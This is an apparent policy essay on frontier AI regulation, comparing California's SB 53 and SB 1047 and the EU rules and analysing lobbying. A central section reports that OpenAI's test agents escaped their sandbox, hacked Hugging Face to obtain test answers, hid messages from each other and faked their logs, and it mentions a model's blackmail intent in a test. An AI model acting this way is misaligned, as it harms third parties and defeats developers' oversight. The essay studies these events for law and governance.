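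So the Code combines a plan with a standard of care. A "state of the art" standard has the advantage that it changes with the field, but if every developer tests badly, bad testing meets the standard. The company also still makes the hardest decision, which is how much risk to accept. Unlike the public in California, the AI Office receives the company's reasons, and it can at least challenge them.

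### What developers have promised

How well this form of duty works depends heavily on what developers put in their plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish them. The researchers, from SaferAI, drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on every criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100%, weighted the scores by importance and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions.

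Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by copying the best existing framework on every criterion, was 54%, three times the median.

| Dimension | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
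| Reducing risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governance within the company | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

The gap is widest for governance, where companies can borrow practices such as internal audit from banks and other businesses, but most hadn't. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero. The ceiling is lowest for analysing risk, which suggests that nobody in the industry yet knows how to do it well. A legislature could require better governance now, but it can't require developers to use methods of risk analysis that don't exist yet.

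Many of the other gaps concern what would count as too dangerous. Eight companies had almost no numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities and relied on phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help is meaningful. None stated the risk it would accept as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but didn't say what probability of such harm it would tolerate. No company committed to a process for discovering unforeseen kinds of risk. Plans for keeping control of a model that works against its developer were especially thin.

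Companies also kept considerable discretion. xAI wrote that it "may" temporarily shut down a system in some circumstances. OpenAI and Anthropic reserved the right to take competitors' behaviour into account, and Anthropic's policy allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer reached dangerous capabilities without equivalent safeguards. Such a clause is defensible for one company, since its restraint would then prevent little harm. But if every framework contains one, the least careful developer can lower the standard for everyone.

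xAI's record shows how a self-written promise can give way. Its draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability, and the final framework, published in August, left them out. The company also released Grok 4 without the usual document reporting test results, although it had committed to sharing them. SB 53 was not yet in force. It would now require a summary of the assessments, but it wouldn't have required xAI to keep the thresholds from a draft.

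These scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may be more or less careful in private than its framework suggests. They checked whether a framework described a process, not whether the process was any good, and they deliberately chose a demanding benchmark. SaferAI had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy they had scored, so its 34% is out of date.

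Their comment on enforcement is more troubling for California than any of the scores. SB 53 allows a fine for each violation of a developer's own framework, but what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear". If a company promises to act "as appropriate", a prosecutor has to show that its conduct was inappropriate by the company's own standards. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework", which the researchers found less comprehensive than its main policy. If other companies do the same, their fuller promises may be in documents that the law doesn't enforce.

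### Trust but verify

Defenders of this approach accept that early plans will be poor. Bommasani and colleagues called the approach "trust but verify", in which companies disclose what they do and outsiders check it. They didn't want governments to wait for proof of harm, and argued that modelling, simulations and the history of other industries also count as evidence. They also wanted laws to produce new evidence by requiring published test results and accident reports, and by protecting whistleblowers.

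*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, restated the case after SB 53 had been law for a year. It described an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench mistakes, but late ones may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law that makes companies reveal what they know is meant to ease this dilemma, because it can start early and improve the rules that follow. The report called for California to go beyond SB 53 by building up independent testing and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research.

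This is a good argument for requiring disclosure soon, but a weaker one for SB 53 in its present form, because evidence is only useful to legislators if they can compare it. The act's own findings call for "standardized, and objective reporting", yet each developer chooses its own thresholds and tests. The act also provides little verification. The legislature dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and replaced public disclosure of developers' assessments of models they use internally with confidential summaries to a state office.

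A light law can also entrench mistakes. Bommasani and colleagues themselves warned that early choices shape later policy, and New York and Illinois have already adopted similar frameworks. SB 53 instructs California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of who the law covers, but not whether to change what those developers must do. Some of the people assessing the approach also helped to design it. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the first, helped to write the second, and has since joined Anthropic.

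### Objections to regulating by risk

A law can require developers to write excellent plans and still require the wrong things of them. Kaminski (2023) argued in *Regulating the Risks of AI* that lawmakers who choose risk regulation also adopt its assumptions, knowingly or not. Risk regulation usually assumes that people will use a technology and tries to fix its faults, though sometimes the better decision is not to use it. It works best on harms that officials can count. It can disguise political choices as technical ones, and it typically does nothing to compensate people who are injured.

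Kaminski was writing mostly about AI in areas such as hiring and health care, but much of the criticism also applies to the frontier laws. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A slow loss of human control over important institutions might never produce such an incident. California also lets each company decide in its own framework how large a chance of 50 deaths the public should bear, which is a political question. SB 53's fines don't compensate victims, though victims keep their existing rights to sue.

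The European Code partly answers the first objection, since a signatory must withhold a model whose risks it finds unacceptable. But signatories assess one model at a time. The Code does not cover whether anyone should build strong AI at all, and a developer's risk assessment is a strange place to decide that.

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford University essay, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues examined four popular proposals: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They argued that a proposal can be poorly suited to the harm it is meant to prevent, and that its aims can conflict. Protecting privacy, for instance, can make discrimination harder to detect, because testers need data about people's race or sex. Licensing may keep out smaller competitors. Audits need independent auditors, and no American agency was well placed to conduct or supervise the audits.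 All four proposals also need agreed standards and measurements, which the field lacked.

Guha and colleagues' main example of mismatch is biological weapons. In an exercise at MIT, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four possible pandemic pathogens and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. Guha and colleagues found much the same pointers on Wikipedia. They thought controls on laboratories and suppliers of materials might do more good than controls on language models. SB 53 partly reflects this view, because it excludes risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

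The comparison with Wikipedia works less well for current models, because they can carry out a cyberattack as well as describe one. Ziosi and colleagues report that models have found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The warning about agreed standards has held up better, as the safety frameworks show.

The essay is also less critical of California's approach than its title suggests. Six of its authors, including Cuéllar and Rishi Bommasani, later worked on the California report, and the essay's own recommendations include incident reporting and oversight of outside auditors. Its argument is strongest against an early licensing system, in which officials would have to decide whether a model was safe without an accepted way of finding out.

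### Restrictions on publishing research

Some advocates of strict limits would also stop researchers from publishing discoveries that make strong AI easier to build. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech, makes this difficult. Mark and Scher, who favour constraining dangerous AI, concluded that classifying AI research as secret and enforcing the classification would be a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before it occurs. Courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional, so the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

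The government failed to meet that test in 1971, when it tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret Defense Department study. In 1979, it persuaded a federal judge to block a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published related material, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. Even that precedent may not help much with AI, because everyone already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do. Mark and Scher doubted that a court would accept a speculative danger, even to human survival, without hard evidence.

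Restrictions on releasing models are easier to defend. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not a model's weights (its trained parameters), because these instruct a machine and don't express ideas. If a court did treat a licensing system as a restraint on speech, it could still allow the system as long as officials decided promptly, applicants could appeal to a judge, the government had to justify each refusal and the law set clear standards. A law that let an agency refuse any model it thought "unsafe" would be open to challenge. A numerical pass mark would be less open to challenge, but legislators would have to choose the number before anyone knew what a safe score was.

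## Why California's law did not cover the 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents

A duty to report accidents should be easier to write than a duty to prevent them, because legislators can ask what went wrong without knowing how to build a safe model. California's SB 53 includes a reporting duty. In the law's seventh month, OpenAI lost control of models it was testing and they attacked another company, but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the incident.

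The attack began during a test of how well the models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and confined them to an isolated test environment, according to *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED. The models were running as agents, software that carries out tasks with little human direction. They left the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to steal the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the state's later court filing, which Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) summarises.

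Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Nobody reported an injury.

The Governor's Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

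### The four kinds of reportable incident

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. The California Legislature listed four kinds of event that count as critical safety incidents.

One category is unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt, so the attack does not qualify, whatever the agents accessed. Another category is loss of control of a frontier model. OpenAI clearly lost control, but this category also requires death or bodily injury.

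Another category is harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The conduct that the statute lists under catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developer's control, and the attack involved both. But the risk must also be one of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in property damage. A lawyer might argue that these minimums apply only to the risk, and not to the harm that results. That is a strained reading, since a risk of mass harm has hardly materialised when no mass harm has occurred.

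The remaining category comes much closer to covering the attack. It applies when a frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. No one has to be hurt, but the deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

There is good evidence that the agents were deceptive. METR, the model-evaluation organisation, found that they had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. METR published these findings in late August, after Snow had testified.

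The law excludes evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior," which refers to deceiving the developer. That wording is narrower than KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, and nobody asked the agents to fake their logs or attack a real company. OpenAI could reply that telling a model to hack, with its safeguards off, also invites it to evade controls. A court could accept either argument.

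The condition about increased risk is just as uncertain. Several hundred agents that can escape and break into one company might have broken into a hospital instead, which suggests that the danger of a catastrophe was higher than people had thought. But these agents broke in to get test answers and did limited damage. The statute sets no threshold for a "material" increase, and the developer judges first, because it must report only after discovering a qualifying incident. Snow's conclusion is therefore clearly right for three of the categories but open to challenge for the fourth.

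All four categories apply only to frontier models, so for the law to cover the attack, the models involved also had to exceed the compute threshold. OpenAI said they were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, but outsiders cannot check whether either exceeds it.

SB 53 covers risks from a model's development as well as its release, and the state's reporting form must ask whether an incident involved internal use. The models were therefore not outside the law just because OpenAI was only testing them. A larger gap is the law's requirement that somebody be hurt.

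Even if the law had required OpenAI to report the attack, the public would have learned less from that report than it did from OpenAI's voluntary disclosure. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may share them with the governor, the legislature or the federal government, and from January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary without names.

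### What the legislature took out

An earlier version of the bill had a broader definition. The table compares the draft that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July 2025 with the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September.

| Kind of incident | Draft of July 2025 | Law as signed | Would the draft have covered the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference with model weights | Any unauthorised access, alteration or theft | Only if it results in death or bodily injury | Unclear; the agents also entered OpenAI's own research systems |
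| Catastrophic harm | Based on a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Based on a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury, or damage to money or property rights | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Probably, if Hugging Face's losses count as damage |
| Deceiving the developer | Outside a test designed to elicit it | The same, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably, unless a court applied the exception for tests |

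The July text would probably have required OpenAI to report the attack, and to the attorney general instead of the emergency office. In its analysis of the September version, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said that certain incident categories had been narrowed to those that "actually result in harm". It listed this change among the amendments made "to address opposition concerns". Two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless the legislature amended it.

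Some narrowing was arguably reasonable. The draft's first category had no test of seriousness, so a company might have had to report an employee who opened a file of weights without permission. But the amendments also undermined the purpose of reporting, which the committee's analysis describes as identifying potential harms "before escalating into catastrophes". Three of the four categories now require death, injury or catastrophe, and the fourth requires proof of deception. A developer does not have to report a model that openly escapes and robs a company, as long as the model doesn't trick the developer or injure anyone.

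California's data breach law already took a different approach. It requires companies to notify people when an intruder acquires certain personal information about them, even if no one has lost money yet. Legislators could similarly have required companies to report an escaped model even if it had not caused harm.

### The European definition

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. It defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

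The EU's definition is broader than California's. It counts serious harm to property without a billion-dollar minimum. It could also cover the theft of personal data, even if nobody suffered any other harm, because the EU treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right. Whether the July attack met the definition would depend on what the five datasets contained and how much damage the agents did. The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice is clearer, since it gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models.

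The EU's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before the provider puts it on the market, so an unreleased model in an internal test seems clearly exempt. But another of its articles requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks arising from a model's "development", which is hard to reconcile with a complete exemption for development work. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in Europe at the time, the Commission would have a stronger argument about that model than about the unreleased one. However, the agents acted together, and a reporting duty that depends on which model did what would be very awkward to apply.

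So California's law can apply to a model in testing but requires a great deal of harm, while the European law requires less harm but may not apply during testing. A drafter could write a law that covers testing and uses the lower harm threshold.

### Whether SB 1047 would have covered the attack

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. In July 2026 Wiener still called SB 53 strong and told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor on a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. Later he told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". He was running for Congress at the time and had an obvious interest in being proved right, but the bill's text gives his claim considerable support.

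The California Legislature's *California Senate Bill 1047* would have required developers, before training began, to have cybersecurity safeguards, the ability to shut a model down completely, and reasonable measures against critical harm, a term covering mass casualties and comparably grave damage. Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors and report each "artificial intelligence safety incident" affecting a covered model to the attorney general.

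The bill defined such an incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways. These included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The July attack fits both. The definition did not require injury or deception, and it had no exception for evaluations.

SB 1047 did require a demonstrable increase in the risk of critical harm, which is close to the condition in SB 53's fourth category, and OpenAI could have disputed it in the same way. The bill would probably have required a report, but Wiener was more confident of this than the text allows. It also used the same 10²⁶ threshold and added a minimum training cost, so it would still have been uncertain whether these models qualified.

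It is harder to say whether the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, argued that it would have required audits and made companies take measures against losing control of their models. Unlike SB 53, it would have required safeguards during training. But its ban on using models that posed an unreasonable risk made an exception for training and reasonable evaluation, so OpenAI could still have run a hacking test. The yearly audits were to start in 2026, and a company might not have finished its first by July. An auditor would also have had to notice the flaw in the test environment that OpenAI's staff had missed.

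When he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company deployed its system in a high-risk setting, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about where AI was heading. Eight members of Congress from California had urged him to veto the bill, calling the concerns behind it "hypothetical".

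The attack counts against some of Newsom's reasoning. It came from a leading company's advanced models, which were the focus of SB 1047, and OpenAI had not deployed them in any setting, high-risk or otherwise. He may yet be right about small models, but that is a poor reason to prefer SB 53, which also leaves them out. His request for evidence was more reasonable in 2024, when no company had disclosed anything like this attack. He wrote in the same message that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

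Governor Newsom's office now replies that he signed SB 53, which "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". That is only partly true of the law's definition of a critical safety incident. The Department of Technology's yearly recommendations do not cover that definition, so nothing in the statute prompts the legislature to revisit it.

Most of the members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 declined to comment or did not respond to Mission Local. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna said they had no regrets. Khanna would prefer federal regulation through an AI safety institute with authority over reinforcement learning, which he blamed for the attack. Someone who prefers federal regulation can still think a state law is better than nothing until Congress acts, and Congress has not yet passed a comprehensive AI law.

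A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was never meant to capture "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". That is a sensible reason to exclude cases where an ordinary criminal steals an employee's password, but a weak reason to exclude cases where the company's own model is the intruder. A definition could easily separate the two. The office could also handle the extra reports. If five companies each reported 80 losses of control a year, it would receive about eight reports a week.

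### OpenAI's request and the outside investigation

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes soon after OpenAI did, and SB 53 did not require them to report those either. On 3 August Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such attacks. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, as described in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it.

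The company wanted the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for behaviour that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. The company also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

OpenAI's wording would cover the attack on Hugging Face, provided the datasets were confidential. Because it includes the word "could", it might also cover a failed attempt. But it would not cover an escape that affected only the developer's own systems, even though agents had compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure before they reached anyone else. It might also exclude agents that vandalised or took over a website without reading anything secret. If a legislature adopted this wording unchanged, the law would be based on the last accident and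 worded by the company that had it.

Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model could be dangerous before release was still new to policymakers. He did find OpenAI's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny". Miles Brundage, who once ran policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies could not complain about an irresponsible race while fighting "commonsense guardrails". The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico reported that it was unclear whether the changes could pass in time.

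Because OpenAI had no legal duty to disclose details of the attack, the public depended on what the company chose to share. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems, investigate the attack, and they published their report in late August. Mission Local reported that the investigation covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. At the company's request, the researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem.

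The investigators could therefore explain in detail what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI's managers should have stopped them sooner. Calvin thought the investigators had done a good job within those limits, and noted that their report covered almost none of the organisation's failures. A government inquiry would naturally start with those failures, and the company would have less control over how far the inquiry went.

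### The attorney general's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September. His office served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September and announced it in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

California Attorney General Bonta alleges in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that in the preceding weeks the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, that it broke its own policies, and that it misled the public about its safeguards. He also alleges that it obstructed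 his investigation by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

One allegation bears directly on the reporting duty. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If both numbers are right, the public had not heard of more than 50 incidents, and the state learned the total only by investigating. Most of them may have been trivial, but a legislature deciding whether to change the law would want to know about them.

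Bonta has built the case on laws that are older and more general than SB 53. The complaint's title page cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute. Neither that page nor the introduction, which sets out the main allegations, cites SB 53. SB 53 could still play a supporting part, since the Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and lets the state use a breach of another statute as proof of one.

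Apart from its reporting duty, SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published safety framework and forbids materially false or misleading statements about how it manages catastrophic risk. Bonta's allegations resemble violations of both rules. To use them, however, he would have to show that OpenAI broke the published framework, which may differ from its internal policies, or that its statements concerned a risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. The law also exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. By contrast, the Unfair Competition Law covers unfair and deceptive conduct of any size, and a public nuisance claim requires only interference with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people.

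These laws also allow remedies aimed at the conduct itself. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, remove the danger, repay money and surrender profits. But a lawsuit is slow, and a judge with no special knowledge of AI may end up deciding how a company should contain its models.

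OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. He added that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The other laboratories' disclosures support his claim that they had identified the same challenge, but they do not show that OpenAI took reasonable care, since a whole industry can be careless.

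### Incompetence, compromise or a first attempt

California's legislators foresaw this kind of attack, so the law's failure to cover it is not strong evidence that they cannot write rules for advanced AI. The findings at the start of SB 53 list AI-enabled hacking and loss of control among the dangers, and the committee analysis warns that the most serious risks may appear well before a company releases a model. Although legislators could not have known the details, the July 2025 draft contained language that would probably have covered the attack, which the legislature removed to reduce opposition.

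That draft was a year old when the agents attacked Hugging Face, so the legislature's main problem was political. Newsom had already vetoed one bill, and Wiener needed his signature on the next. A broader definition might have led to a second veto and no law. This is a fair defence of Wiener, but an effective rule does not make the public safer if the legislature cannot pass it.

Some of the fault lies in the drafting. Legislators could have specified whether "this behavior" means deception or hacking, and who measures whether risk has "materially increased," a condition for a report. These omissions are ordinary in a first statute, written before any company had disclosed an accident of this kind. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company met the law's thresholds for a report when the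 law passed. Legislators had set those thresholds above everything they had seen, and had no real case to check the wording against.

Lawmakers now have an example of such an attack, and a short amendment could fix the definition. Restoring the July draft's words about damage to money or property would cover most attacks like this one, and deleting the test of increased risk would cover many of the rest. OpenAI's request also weakens the industry's case against any change. If California leaves the definition as it is, lawmakers' inexperience with such attacks will no longer explain the gap.

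## What legislators know and who advises them

California's legislature deleted words that would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face, so its members can't simply have failed to think of them. People who call legislators unfit to regulate AI may mean that legislators don't understand the technology, that they know only what the industry tells them, or that they understand it but yield to pressure. Expert staff would help with the first problem and independent information with the second, but neither would do much to help legislators resist pressure.

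Each charge requires different evidence. If legislators are ignorant, their bills should contain mistakes that nobody wanted. If they depend on the industry, the facts and numbers in their bills should come from companies. If they yield to pressure, there should be a stronger draft that they weakened after companies objected.

### What legislators know

Forty of the 132 members of the Ohio General Assembly answered an anonymous poll about AI in March 2026. Most said they used it in their work, but Axios' *Ohio lawmakers use AI, but are unsure how to regulate it* (2026) describes persistent confusion over how to regulate AI and who should do it. Their uncertainty is weak evidence of ignorance, since many experts are also unsure how to regulate AI.

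Congress seems short of people who could advise its members on AI. In Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes "a dearth of technical talent", especially on the right. Congressional staff tell him that their boss wants to do something on AI but has given them no other direction. The foundation runs a fellowship to train such staff, which probably helps, though they may also pick up the think tank's opinions.

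Members also have little time to learn. According to Scherer, after the 2012 elections the Democratic Party's House campaign committee advised the party's newest members to spend four to five hours a day on fundraising and outreach calls, about twice the time it expected them to spend on hearings and votes.

Congress founded the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to advise it on technology. The office had about 140 staff and a budget of roughly $22 million when a new Republican majority stopped funding it in 1995. A board with equal numbers from each party oversaw its reports, which set out options without recommending one. The Congressional Research Service still answers members' questions, and in 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, set up a team that writes technology assessments. Neither fully replaces the old office, whose studies, however, often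 took more than a year, which would be slow for AI.

In California, committee staff write an analysis of each bill for members to read before they vote. The July 2025 analysis of SB 53 for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection is mostly good. It explains how reinforcement learning can produce behaviour that nobody intended, and it quotes warnings from Google and OpenAI that their models were approaching dangerous thresholds. It also warns that more efficient training may reduce the computation needed to build a dangerous model, which is the main weakness of California's computation threshold.

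The analysis also contains some bad mistakes. It describes the bill as covering developers with access to 10²⁶ operations "per second", but the threshold is the total for all of training. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so under that reading a developer would need about 100 billion of them for the bill to cover it. The analysis also says that chatbots make up half of all internet activity, but the article it cites is about bots, which include programs that merely copy web pages.

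Staff revised their July statement that one of Anthropic's models had blackmailed an engineer in a test, writing in September that the model had "indicated an intent" to do so. But the September analysis repeats the claim about chatbots and again describes the computation threshold as a rate. Neither mistake appears in the statute. A member who read either analysis would have known enough to vote sensibly, even if not enough to draft the bill alone.

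Legislators had even less time to read the amended bill. They amended it heavily on 5 September, and the committee heard it on 11 September. The Assembly passed it the next day by 59 votes to 7, after suspending a procedural rule, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Some groups might not have had time to update their positions on the bill, according to the September analysis.

### Where their information comes from

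Legislators learn about technical subjects mainly from committee hearings and lobbyists, and only members of the relevant committee hear the witnesses. Hadfield (2026) argues in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that AI makes this dependence worse. A government can crash-test a car or pay for a trial of a medical device, but questioning a chatbot doesn't reveal which filters or training methods produced its answers. Universities can't afford to build their own frontier models, so the only people who can answer some questions may be company employees bound by confidentiality agreements.

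SB 53 shows some of this dependence. Anthropic gave technical assistance with the bill, and its author, Scott Wiener, talked with TechNet, a trade association, the San Francisco Public Press reported. When the committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million in July, its staff noted that Anthropic had used the same number in a proposal published nine days earlier.

But legislators also had sources outside the industry. The bill drew on a report by academics the governor had appointed, and its sponsors included the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group with a machine-learning expert on its staff. Information from companies doesn't always favour them. The committee used Google's and OpenAI's warnings about their own models to argue for more disclosure.

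The European Union depends on industry in another way, because its AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to private standards bodies. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, point out that the experts on these bodies' committees mostly work for the companies that will use the standards. That arrangement worked well for screw threads and steam boilers, because hardly anyone disagreed about the aim. It is less suitable for deciding how much unfairness to allow in a hiring system, which is a political choice.

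In 2023, Hadfield proposed a national registry with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly that would keep officials from having to depend on what each company chose to publish. Developers would confidentially tell the government how large each frontier model was, what data they had used, how they had tested it and what risks they knew of. They wouldn't have to meet any safety standard. Businesses that bought access to an unregistered model would face penalties, which would give developers a commercial reason to register. Officials would still rely on the companies' own accounts, but they could compare them.

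California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets from the safety frameworks they publish, and the Public Press found that the law gives the state no authority to read the redacted text. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general the full text.

### What lobbying changed

The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists thirteen ways legislators had narrowed SB 53 to meet objections. Besides the changes to incident reports and the law's scope, they cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. They also added the good-faith exception for false statements and stopped cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

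The history of the audit requirement is good evidence of pressure. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) describes how the committee added yearly independent audits in July over the industry's objections. The committee's staff explained why developers shouldn't be the only judges of their own compliance, and delayed the audits until 2030 so there would be enough auditors. By September, the bill no longer required audits.

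Staff had also warned that the computation threshold might become outdated, so legislators knew about the problem when they deleted its remedy, the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

It is harder to establish who asked for each change. The Assembly's appropriations committee decides in secret which bills go forward, and SB 53 came out of it in August with an amendment that weakened the bill. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the later changes followed discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. When the paper asked who had made individual edits, Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer". As late as November, Wiener could not recall key details of the last-minute changes.

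Lobbying doesn't explain everything the law lacks. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* notes that an earlier draft already left out liability for harm caused by models, though Wiener may have omitted it to avoid another veto. Legislators also broadened the law by halving the number of casualties that counts as catastrophic, after Bauer-Kahan asked where the original figure of 100 had come from. Opponents may also have persuaded legislators with good arguments, since expensive audits by inexperienced auditors might achieve little.

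Jim Steyer, founder of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, alleged that money would influence Governor Newsom's decision on California's AI safety bill. "He needs money from the tech industry", Steyer said, as quoted in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Newsom later signed the bill.

Other bills met the same resistance. On the eve of adjournment that September, Bauer-Kahan held back her own bill against discrimination by automated systems, partly because of industry concerns, according to Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025). The Public Press thought New York's bill had withstood lobbying better, since it kept fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences. The bill's maximum fine for a first violation was $10 million, but by November 2026 The Paypers reported it as $1 million,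 the same as California's.

### Regulatory capture and campaign money

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain the regulation they want and shape it for their own benefit, a result now called regulatory capture. One reason is that each company has more at stake than each member of the public. Suppose a safety rule would cost five developers $100 million each and spare 40 million Californians $20 each in expected harm. The public would gain $800 million and the companies would lose $500 million, so the rule would be worth having. But each company could sensibly spend millions to defeat it, while hardly anyone would take a day off work to campaign for a rule that would save them $20.

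An industry can capture its regulator without bribery. Officials and executives may share a profession and move between government and company jobs, and a regulator that gets all its information from the companies it regulates may come to see problems as they do.

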